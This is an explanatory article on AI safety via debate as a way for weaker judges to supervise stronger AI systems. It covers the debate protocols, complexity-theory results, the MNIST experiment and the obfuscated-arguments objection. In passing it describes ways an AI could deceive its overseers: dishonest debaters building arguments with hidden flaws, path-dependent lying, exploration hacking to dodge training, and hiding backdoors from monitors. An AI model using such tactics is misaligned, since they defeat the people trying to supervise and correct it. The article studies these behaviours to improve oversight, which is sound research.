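# Equal capability between debaters as a defense against superhuman deception

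## What AI debate is and what it means for debaters to be equally capable

AI debate is a method for training or checking AI systems in which two systems argue over a question before a judge who knows less than they do. The judge picks a winner, which receives the reward. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. "Debate" also refers to techniques in which several copies of a model discuss a problem and settle it by majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish these techniques, which are meant to improve answers, from debate before a judge, which is meant to improve supervision.

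### Rewarding work that one cannot check

Developers train language models partly on judgements of their output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, and training makes the highly rated kind of answer more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) compares the difficulty to paying an expert according to how good the answer looks to a non-expert, which gives the expert a reason to be persuasive. The persuasive answer is often the good one on small tasks, but less often on large tasks, where the non-expert runs short of time and attention.

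*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need so long to verify it that rating a single contract would cost too much. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics for different subgroups and then write up the most surprising one. The finding would look respectable but be worth very little, and a rater who saw only the finished paper would have trouble telling.

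Neither case requires the system to intend anything, because training that rewards whatever passes inspection will favour flaws that inspectors miss. Superhuman deception is the extreme case, in which a system is so good at producing such flaws that no unaided person catches them.

### The debate game

The game that Irving and colleagues propose has five parts.

1. Both debaters receive a question.
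2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning, so whatever one gains the other loses.

*AI safety via debate* gives the example of deciding where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The judge hadn't thought of the passport or the expedited service, but can follow each point once a debater makes it. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *AI safety via debate* (2018), compares the debaters to expert witnesses arguing before a jury.

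Each debater in this game picks its own answer, so neither has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, giving one debater the correct answer to defend and the other a wrong one. The terms "honest debater" and "dishonest debater" come from this setup. The judge can be a person or a weaker model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds of judge, with two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters.

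In debate training, the judge's verdict can serve as the debaters' reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one debater, the solver, solve a mathematics problem and the other, the critic, attack the solution. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces the human rater.) They ran the judge, a smaller model, eight times on each exchange. If the solver won six of the eight votes, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

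Both of those debaters were the same model, trained through self-play, in which a model plays against a copy of itself, as the strongest Go programs have done. Each batch of training data included games in which the model played the solver and games in which it played the critic, and both kinds updated the same model. An advantage of self-play is that the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner.

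Such training is meant to end in an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither debater gains by changing only its own. Suppose the judge can rank any two vacation destinations, and Alice, who answers first, names the second-best one. Bob names the best and wins. Alice would do better to name the best destination, her only safe answer, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts a protocol, meaning the rules of the debate and its rewards, as successful if every equilibrium leads the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly. Real training may stop well short of any equilibrium, and OpenAI conceded in 2018 that it had no theoretical guarantee of reaching one.

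### Recursive debate

The full argument for a hard claim may be far too long for any judge to read. In recursive debate, the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. One debater breaks its claim into subclaims, the opponent disputes one of them, and the first debater breaks that one down further. They repeat this until they reach a subclaim the judge can check.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with software. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library, claiming that the library does not do what the coder says. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version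 from the one documented. The judge now only has to look up a version number and never has to understand the whole code change.

In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes, who ran early debate experiments with human debaters, described one debater as having a tree of arguments in its head and the other as walking down the tree to look for a leaf with a flaw in it. If every claim splits into ten subclaims and the tree is five levels deep, it has 100,000 leaves, but the judge has to inspect only one.

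But one leaf is evidence about the other 99,999 only if the opponent is capable enough to choose it well. If a reviewer misses the real bug and disputes a sound line of code, the reviewer will lose and the judge will reward a broken program.

### Three meanings of "equally capable"

Irving and colleagues say that debate needs debaters of roughly equal strength, because a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. They think this is easy to arrange through self-play, which gives both debaters the same weights. Carro and colleagues describe debate as a contest between two equally capable systems. But "equally capable" can mean at least three things, and an argument that is sound under one meaning may fail under another.

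Equal capability can mean that the debaters have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model responds to an input. Two copies with the same weights have learned the same facts and habits. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) relied on this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where they trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them. They expected that if the model "knew about" a mistake as a writer, it would also know about it as a critic. This shared knowledge is useful, but it is about all that shared weights can guarantee.

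Equal capability can mean the same computing budget, that is, the same number of steps in which to think. Two copies of a model with the same weights can have different budgets, because a developer can let one reason for an hour and the other for a minute. Theorists usually mean equal budgets. The guarantee in the 2018 paper assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Li and colleagues report that the early protocols fail once the debaters are "equally computationally powerful, but still computationally bounded". Two unlimited debaters are also equal, so the original guarantee depended on the lack of limits, not on the equality.

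Equal capability can also mean that each debater is as skilled at its own role as the other is at theirs. One debater builds a case, and the other has to find what is wrong with it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied several games between an overseer and a system that tries to get past it, and gave every model a separate Elo rating, as in chess, for each role. If the overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, the overseer wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Equal ratings give even odds, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

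The two ratings did not rise at the same rate. In a game of hiding malicious behaviour in a program, models improved faster at hiding than at detecting as they became more capable, mostly because they more often wrote a working backdoor. In the party game Mafia, detection improved faster than deception. Neither game is a debate, but both show that skill in one role does not reliably predict skill in the other. A low rating is also ambiguous. A model may lose as an inspector because it inspects badly or because inspecting is the harder job, and these problems need different remedies.

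Two debaters can have the same weights and compute budget but different levels of skill. For example, a developer runs two copies of one model and gives each an hour on identical hardware. The first copy writes a long, flawed program, and the second has to find the flaw and explain it to a customer. If training rewarded the model for writing millions of programs but reviewing only a handful, the reviewing copy may well lose to the copy that wrote the program.

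Kenton and colleagues found an imbalance in favor of the critic. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic's attacks grew much longer, the judge favored long text, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. Both sides used the same model weights throughout, though their budgets were probably unequal because the critic wrote so much. Limiting each critique to 150 words restored the balance.

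Irving and colleagues anticipated that speaking first or second might give one of two identical debaters an advantage. They suggested having both make their statements simultaneously, or holding two debates with the speaking order reversed in the second.

### Knowing, locating and convincing

An equally capable debater, on the proponents' view, can expose a lie. "Expose" joins three steps that can come apart.

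A debater may know that its opponent's answer is wrong but be unable to locate the error, or locate the error but be unable to convince the judge. An accountant whose ledger does not balance is in the same position. She knows that one of several thousand entries is wrong, but finding it may take her all week. She then has to persuade a manager who has never read a ledger, while a colleague insists that the entry is fine.

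Saunders and colleagues measured the gap between knowing that an answer is flawed and locating the flaw. They compared how well a model could tell good answers from bad with how well it could state a valid criticism. On summaries, the model was better at judging quality than at stating valid criticisms, and larger models did not close the gap. On some simpler tasks, such as addition, the reverse was true. They suggest that the gap on summaries could arise, for example, because a model might recognise a careless author's writing style and mark the summary down without having found a mistake in it. That kind of knowledge is no use in a debate. A debater can exploit the same gap on purpose with an obfuscated argument, which Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe in *Debate update*. Both debaters know that such an argument is flawed, but neither can feasibly find the flaw.

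The clearest evidence that a critic can know the right verdict yet struggle to convince the judge comes from Kenton and colleagues, who gave the critic the correct verdicts during a separate round of training. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for persuading the judge of the true verdict. They suspect that the judge was hard to persuade or the training signal was noisy. In either case, the slow improvement was not due to an inability to recognise wrong solutions.

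In 2018, Irving and colleagues made a similar distinction between discovering a lie and refuting it. They considered letting each debater read the other's internal activations, the intermediate values a model computes as it works. They wrote that this would make intentional lies trivial to discover, "if not to refute".

### The reply and the objections to it

Proponents of debate argue that although no person can reliably catch a lie told by a system far more capable than any person, a second system as capable as the first can. They reason that the second system has the same knowledge and is rewarded for winning, so it will look for the flaw and show it to the judge, who then has to assess one small point instead of the whole work. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* argues that if one of two copies of an AI gives an answer that is not to the best of its knowledge, the other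 can point that out and win. This argument depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call their central claim and treat as an empirical question in any given setting.

Relying on equal capability as a defense faces four objections. First, a flawed argument may take less work to make than to refute, in which case equal resources would favour the dishonest debater. Second, training may fail to make the two debaters equally good at their different jobs, even when they share all their weights. Third, a debater that could expose the other may choose not to. For example, it may avoid the winning counterargument throughout training so that training never reinforces it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Fourth, the judge may hear the truth and still be misled. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out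 what a developer would have to show before relying on a system trained through debate. The requirements include debate rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, training that comes close to an equilibrium, a guarantee against exploration hacking, and human judgements that reliably reward correct answers.

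## The case that an equally capable honest debater can expose any lie

If Irving and colleagues are right that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", a liar facing an equally capable opponent has the harder task and no extra ability to do it with. Proponents of debate therefore think the judge does not need to be as capable as the debaters. The liar would still be at a disadvantage if both debaters became more powerful, as long as debaters improved at finding flaws as fast as they improved at hiding them. This is why proponents hope debate could work on systems far beyond human ability.

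### Why lying might be the harder job

One reason is how the debate is judged. In competitive debating between people, a team loses points if it leaves any of its opponents' arguments unanswered, so teams benefit from making a great many arguments. Irving and colleagues want the judge to instead reward a debater for exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments. Under that rule, a liar who supports one false claim with another gives its opponent two false claims to attack.

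The honest debater also has less to invent. True statements already fit together, while a liar has to make each new statement fit everything the judge can check. Irving and colleagues tried this out in a game where two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and a third, the judge, does not. One player tells the truth about the animal and the other lies. Both can say anything and draw rectangles to show where they mean. Each can also reveal a single pixel to the judge, and neither can fake its colour.

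Suppose Alice says, truthfully, that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They narrow the dispute until they disagree about one pixel, and Alice reveals it. Often she does not need to, because if Bob knew she had misstated a pixel's colour, he could win immediately by revealing it himself, so he concedes the point if he does not.

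When OpenAI staff played the game informally, the honest player usually won. According to OpenAI's announcement, they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because people find it hard to make up a detailed lie. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) describes how a judge can ruin the game by giving each player 15 seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest player reads them off, while the liar stumbles. An AI system may be able to lie fluently at speed, so some of the honest player's advantage probably comes from a human weakness, and the game is weak evidence that lying is harder for a machine.

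*FindTheFlaws* (2025), which presents annotated errors for oversight research, states the claim conditionally. If making false claims is reliably harder than refuting them, honest debaters should have the advantage, and debaters would race to point out flaws instead of building elaborate deceptions. If the claim is true, Irving and colleagues "hope" that in every equilibrium both debaters look for the most convincing way to tell the truth, that self-play can get close to such an equilibrium and stay there, and that the resulting system is about as capable as one trained without safety measures.

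### Why the debaters must be matched

Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go, and the comparison shows why they want debaters "approximately matched in strength". Suppose AlphaZero, a program that plays Go far better than any person, recommends a move. A novice can't tell whether the move is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can answer with a countermove, the first copy can reply, and so on until the end of the game, when the novice only has to see which side has the higher score. The score is evidence about the recommended move because the players are equally strong, whereas AlphaZero would beat a beginner whether the move was good or bad.

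*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* considers debaters who are poor at predicting which arguments will win. They will miss important points and give worse answers, but the article expresses hope that misleading the judge will still be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are "reasonably well matched". On this view, equal ability protects the judge from deception even when both debaters are weak, but only high ability protects the judge from mistakes.

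In this argument, a "lie" means only an answer that is worse than the best one the AI knows. If both copies sincerely believe the same falsehood, neither will expose it, and the judge will hear a well-argued debate and still reach the wrong answer.

### A lie about prime numbers

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes, the whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, to show how an honest debater can expose a liar. There are 25 primes up to 100, 15 of them no greater than 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but does not have time to test all 100 numbers.

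The judge asks Alice to split her count into two halves. She says 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. The two figures have to add up to 26, or the judge will catch her at once. But the true figures add up to 25, so at least one of hers is false. Bob picks the false half, and Alice has to split that one too. If she always gives one true figure and one false one, the debate runs as follows.

| Halvings so far | Numbers in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
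|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 1 | 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 2 | 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 95–100 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 98–100 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 98–99 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 99 | 1 | 0 |

After seven halvings, Alice is committed to claiming that 99 is prime. The judge notices that 99 is 9 times 11, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else or told several lies at once, but Bob would always have had a false figure to pick. If she had said 25 and split it truthfully, he would have had nothing to attack, so her best opening claim is the true one.

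The judge's work grows very little as the range gets larger. Doubling the range adds one halving, so a debate about the primes up to 2^100, a 31-digit number, takes a hundred halvings. That range contains more than 10^28 primes, and a judge who can add and check whether one number is prime could catch Alice miscounting them by one.

Bob's work does grow. To pick the false half, he needs to know the true counts, and the fastest method Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for the numbers up to 2^n. When n is 100, that is about 10^15 steps, which a computer can manage. When n is 400, it is about 10^60 steps, which no computer can manage, although the judge would still need only 400 halvings. If Bob had to guess, then even in the small example he would have only one chance in 128 of following the lie through all seven halvings, assuming Alice always hides it in one half.

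### The theorem behind the argument

Halving works for much more than primes. Irving and colleagues describe how much more using three classes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.
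- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding the solution takes far longer. A large sudoku is an example.
- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Counting primes is in PSPACE, and so is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

Now let the judge be a polynomial-time algorithm H, which reads what the debaters have written and outputs 1 if Alice wins and 0 if Bob does. A judge who answers questions unaided can handle those in P. A judge who checks a solution from a single AI system can handle those in NP. With two debaters, Alice makes a statement x about the question q, Bob replies with y, and the judge computes H(q, x, y). Alice can be certain of winning exactly when

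∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, when there is some statement x that defeats every possible reply y. A longer debate adds more alternations of "there is" and "for every". By the theorem in the 2018 paper, for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer.

The proof takes only two lines because it relies on a textbook result. Any question in PSPACE can be written as ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …), with polynomially many alternations and a polynomial-time H, which serves as the judge. If the answer is yes, Alice has a winning statement at every turn whatever Bob does, and if it is no, Bob has a winning reply.

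The textbook result is proved by repeated halving. A program with m bits of memory can be in at most 2^m different states, so it either stops within about 2^m steps or repeats itself forever. Alice says what the program outputs and what its memory holds halfway through the run. Bob disputes one of the halves. After about m halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge carries out. With 1,000 bits of memory, the run could take 2^1000 steps, but the debate needs only about a thousand rounds. Li and colleagues trace the idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier to a 1981 paper on alternating Turing machines by Chandra and colleagues, so the mathematics is much older than the proposal to apply it to AI.

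Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of such a debate the judge has to read. They treat the judge's checking procedure as a circuit of two-input logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, then Alice's values for that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million gates and 63 for a million million million. They prove that, for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits needs to grow only logarithmically with input size, and that it cannot grow more slowly if the answer depends on every bit of the input.

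All of these results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Alice and Bob have to know the outcome of the 2^1000-step run, and its state at every halfway point, before either can play well. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* objects to the 2018 framework because the honest side would have to simulate AI systems for an exponential number of steps. Irving and colleagues acknowledge this assumption, and also that they assume a judge who never makes a mistake. They call the theorem an analogy and do not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. They conclude that, in principle, debate could be limited only by the models' ability and the quality of their training, and not by the judge's signal.

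The halving argument for simulations depends on each step having only one correct result, so it can fail when the simulation involves chance, even if the debaters have unlimited ability. Suppose the question is what typically happens in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice reports a run in which every toss came up heads. Each toss is possible on its own, so Bob can keep halving the run without finding a false step. He could instead point to the total number of heads, which is far too high to be typical, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence exists in general. Fixing the random numbers in advance as part of the question would remove the randomness, but they think real debaters probably could not learn to play that version. They left the problem open.

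### Letting each debater read the other's activations

Real debaters have limited computing power, so one may have thought of something that the other has not. Irving and colleagues compare this to chess and Go, where both players see the whole board but neither sees what the other is planning. They propose that the debaters share activations from earlier turns, which in effect makes the pair one system competing against itself. Developers would have to treat these activations as fixed inputs during training. Otherwise, training could adjust one debater's activations to make the other play badly.

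A lie that is easy to discover in this way may still be hard to refute, because the judge does not read the activations. Suppose Bob sees from Alice's activations that she knows there are only 25 primes up to 100. If he reports this and Alice denies it, the judge has only one debater's word against the other's. Bob still has to pick the half that contains the error at each step until he reaches 99. Alice's activations may help him do that if she has kept track of where she put the extra prime, but they will not help if she does not know where her argument goes wrong.

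### An experiment with handwritten digits

Language models were too weak to debate in 2018, as Quanta Magazine recounts, so Irving and colleagues ran their only machine experiment on pictures. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of white handwritten digits on black backgrounds. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. They trained it in advance on random non-black pixels, and it then identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six pixels and 48.2% from four.

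The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing non-black pixels to the judge. They could choose which pixels to show but could not fake them. Both chose their moves with a search procedure rather than a trained model. For each move, the procedure ran 10,000 trial continuations and used the actual judge to evaluate where each one led. The debaters were about as equal as two debaters can be, since they had the same information, search method and amount of computation.

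| What the judge saw | Accuracy with four pixels | Accuracy with six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to change its answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar committed to one wrong digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The figures for debate average over which side moved first, because the second mover has an edge. OpenAI's announcement gives the intuition that the honest side succeeds because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. In one game, a liar tried to argue that a 5 was a 6 by tracing the curve at the bottom. The honest debater replied with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none.

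With four pixels, debate alone added 11.5 percentage points to the judge's accuracy, and requiring the liar to name its digit at the start added another 25.5. Without that requirement, the liar won if the judge ended up naming any wrong digit, so it could begin by hinting at a 3 and finish with an 8. Once the liar had committed, the honest debater knew which lie to defeat and could choose its pixels accordingly. This version was still fair to the liar, because Irving and colleagues played out all nine wrong digits for each image and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them succeeded. Debaters who argue in words can also avoid committing to one lie, by asserting a claim in one line of argument and denying it in another. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this path-dependent lying.

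Even with commitment, the liar won on 11.1% of the images with six pixels. Most of its successful lies were 8s and 9s. The judge was especially easy to convince that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. Irving and colleagues suspect this happened because debaters could show only non-black pixels. A 5 differs from an 8 mainly in the strokes it lacks, so the best proof that a digit is not an 8 is a black spot where an 8 would be white. The honest debater could see that spot but was not allowed to show it, so more search would not have helped. An equally capable debater can still lose to a lie if the rules bar it from showing the judge the decisive evidence.

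The experiment is a narrow test of debate between powerful AI systems. The debaters could try every move on the judge beforehand, so the results approximate perfect play and don't show whether training would achieve it. The debaters' advantage over the judge was also extra information rather than better reasoning. Finally, their evidence consisted of pixels, which, unlike sentences, cannot be false.

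### The premises the argument needs

Buhl and colleagues set two requirements for a debate protocol. Both debaters must be honest at equilibrium, and this must hold for debaters with realistic computing limits, so that training can reach that equilibrium. Irving and colleagues' theorem bears on the first requirement but leaves the second open. The full case for the honest debater has five premises.

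1. Lying is harder than refuting, on the questions that matter and at the debaters' level of ability. Nobody has proved this in general. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls it a major focus of current work. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, report that most of the effort of Google DeepMind's team on overseeing stronger systems goes into experiments on debate, which it has not yet published.
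2. The debaters are matched in the skills that their roles require, and not only in their weights.
3. The honest debater can find the flaw with the computing power it actually has. Bob needed the true counts of primes, and the theorem simply gives them to him.
4. Each debater plays to win, and plays well enough. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters close to an equilibrium will sometimes miss an argument but will not set out to mislead. They describe this hope as "far from a solid argument".
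5. The dispute ends in something the judge can check, and the judge decides it correctly. Two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never gets to see the coin. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that there may be a threshold of ability below which debate would amplify a judge's biases instead of correcting them, and leaves open which side of it people are on.

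## The objection that a flawed argument costs less to make than to refute

In the prime-counting debate, Bob catches Alice because he knows every true count. If he did not, Alice might need less computation than Bob, because she would only have to make an argument with a mistake somewhere in it, while he would have to find the mistake. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and where it arises, giving both debaters the same amount of computation favours the liar.

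### How human debaters came across the problem

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates about physics that a team at OpenAI ran with people in the second half of 2019. Two people who understood the question stood in for the AI systems, and someone who found it confusing was the judge. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the answer is that it stays the same. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

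Free-form debates did not work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater could ignore or pretend not to understand an awkward question, then return to its most compelling point. The team added recursion to address this problem.

Recursion exposed another weakness. Nobody can define terms precisely in 250 characters, and the liar could change what its words meant depending on which claim came under attack. In one debate about an iceberg with air inside it, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water need not spill, because the air had been displacing water too. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not increase. The team's remedy was cross-examination.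 The honest debater may question a copy of its opponent, saved at the moment it made the claim, and the copy does not know which part of the argument later came into dispute. It therefore can't pick the convenient meaning. (Nobody can copy a human debater, so the team proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate should answer instead.)

The team had no such remedy for the next weakness it found, which came up when Barnes played both debaters on a puzzle about two water pipes. She believed that, without friction, both pipes must squirt water equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But the Bernoulli principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure, seemed to imply a higher pressure in one pipe, which should squirt the water further. Arguing the honest side, Barnes was pretty sure that this argument was wrong but could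 not point to the flaw, even though both debaters were the same person and therefore equally capable.

Barnes and colleagues wanted the verdict to depend on one very small claim, because a judge who doesn't understand a subject is poorly placed to weigh two long arguments about it. They did not want to rely on the judge preferring the perpetual motion argument for being shorter and more compelling.

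By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that a dishonest debater could construct an argument of this kind for every physics question they had been studying. Their evidence was informal. When a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to look for flaws, the answer was "not systematically". Experts new to the arguments might have been better at finding the flaws. But people may not be naturally good at this kind of deception, and an AI trained to win debates might be much better at it.

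### One false step among many

An obfuscated argument has many true steps and very few false ones, and its conclusion depends on all of them. Neither debater knows which steps are false, so the opponent cannot find the flaw by working out what the liar knows.

Barnes and Christiano give a version of this objection in formal logic. Suppose a false claim F rests on two statements, "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. When both debaters think A is as likely to be true as not, neither can tell which statement to dispute. Each statement can rest on two more in the same way, so there are four statements after two rounds and 1,024 after ten, with only one of them false. An honest debater who guesses in every round has one chance in 1,024 of finding it.

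Random checking does little better. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false, and the debater has no clue which. Checking 100 steps at random gives a 10% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance takes 900 checks. If the argument has a million steps, 100 checks give a 0.01% chance.

Even a long argument is fairly safe to check by sampling if it holds up unless many of its steps are wrong. If 50 of the 1,000 steps were false, 100 random checks would find at least one of them more than 99% of the time. Li and colleagues give an example in which a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the claim when fewer than half do. At least 17 of her 66 must be false, so each random check has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one, and ten checks will find one about 95% of the time.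 But if Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the claim, one false entry is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50.

Barnes and colleagues show that a counting debate like the one about primes also fails when the debaters must rely on estimates. Suppose both can count exactly over short ranges and know the total for the whole range, but can only estimate the counts for ranges of intermediate length. Alice overstates the total by 8 and divides the excess evenly between the halves each time she splits the range. Her figures are as plausible as Bob's estimates, so he has to guess which half to dispute. Each guess halves the excess he can expect to find in the remaining range. After ten guesses, the expected excess is 1/128, and by the time the range is short enough to count, Alice's figure for it is very probably correct.

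A single step can also take too much computation to check. In a 2018 forum discussion of the proposal by Irving and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that Alice could run a large computation before the debate and then lie about the result. Bob can't check her claim during the debate unless he has run the computation too. If they have equal computing budgets, he can repeat it only by giving up some of his own preparation, while Alice can lie about the result without having run it.

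### The RSA-2048 example

Barnes and Christiano also use RSA-2048 to illustrate the problem. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number is not prime, but nobody has published its factors.

Suppose the debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater says it does, and offers the result of a primality test with a proof that the test is reliable. The liar says it has none, and argues in two steps that there is no such factor below some number X and none above X. Because its own proof is sound, the honest debater knows that at least one step is false, but it can't say which without knowing something about where the factors are.

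The example is simplest if the liar only considers numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, because exactly one of the two primes lies in that range. An honest debater who always knew which half of the range to dispute could find that prime by halving the range about 1,024 times. So anyone who could reliably refute the liar could also factor the number, even though the liar only had to choose X.

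The example depends on factoring being infeasible, and AI has helped researchers get better at factoring in 2026. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such attacks, still listed that as the public record on December 1 and estimated that RSA-2048 would be about 35 billion times harder to factor than RSA-896. Google DeepMind's attacks on 1024-bit keys leave 2048-bit keys secure, according to *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

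Factoring may be easier than Barnes and Christiano's illustration assumes. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public but did not say which systems have them, so RSA could be affected. If factoring did become easy, Barnes and Christiano could replace it with any problem where knowing that a solution exists is much easier than finding it.

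They don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that factoring is far harder than checking a proof about primality tests. If nobody can find a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that there isn't one, but failing to find a mistake in the liar's two steps is very weak evidence that they are correct. The honest proof may also be short enough to check in full, as a reader of the post suggested. The physics arguments are harder to deal with because it isn't clear that either of these responses would work.

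### Why the judge cannot simply distrust long arguments

A judge that protected itself by rejecting any long argument in which a single error would be fatal would also reject many honest arguments. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out honest arguments for two of the physics puzzles, each already had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded.

The liar can attack such an argument without finding a mistake, just by saying that there is probably one somewhere. In the honest physics arguments, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. That gap matters in a long argument, because if 30 independent claims each have a 96% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is only 29%. At 99% each, it is 74%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim about unfamiliar physics,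 which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

Spot checks hardly help a judge tell a long, sound argument from one with a single false step. Suppose a judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false step. The judge checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A sound argument would always pass this test, and a flawed one would pass it 90% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the argument is sound should rise from 50% to about 53%.

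Asking instead whether the argument is the real reason for the debater's belief would not reliably separate liars from honest experts. An obfuscated argument fails this test because the liar made it up to defend an answer it knew to be wrong. But an honest expert's argument can fail too, because experts often reach an answer through intuition and shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust, and then have to construct a longer argument for the judge.

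Penalising length would also distort what the debaters say. A commenter in the 2018 discussion gave the example of an AI system that writes software. If it can't defend a good design in the space allowed, it will do better to write small or fast programs, because those qualities are easier to defend. Irving replied that one could also call this a bias towards "answers that we can be confident of". He thought the important question was whether it would lead to misleading answers or only to less precise ones, including "I don't know".

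### What debaters with limited computation can establish

The 2018 theorem covers every problem in PSPACE, and Barnes and colleagues used cross-examination to extend it to NEXP, a larger class in which even a written proof may be exponentially long. Both results need debaters with unlimited computing power. Researchers hoped that real debaters, who would lack that power, would have clever ways of representing a huge argument and could expand only the disputed parts for the judge.

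Barnes and Christiano came to think this was "overly optimistic". They argue that if the honest debater has limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with that power. In complexity-theory terms, polynomial-time debaters can establish only what lies in the class MA.

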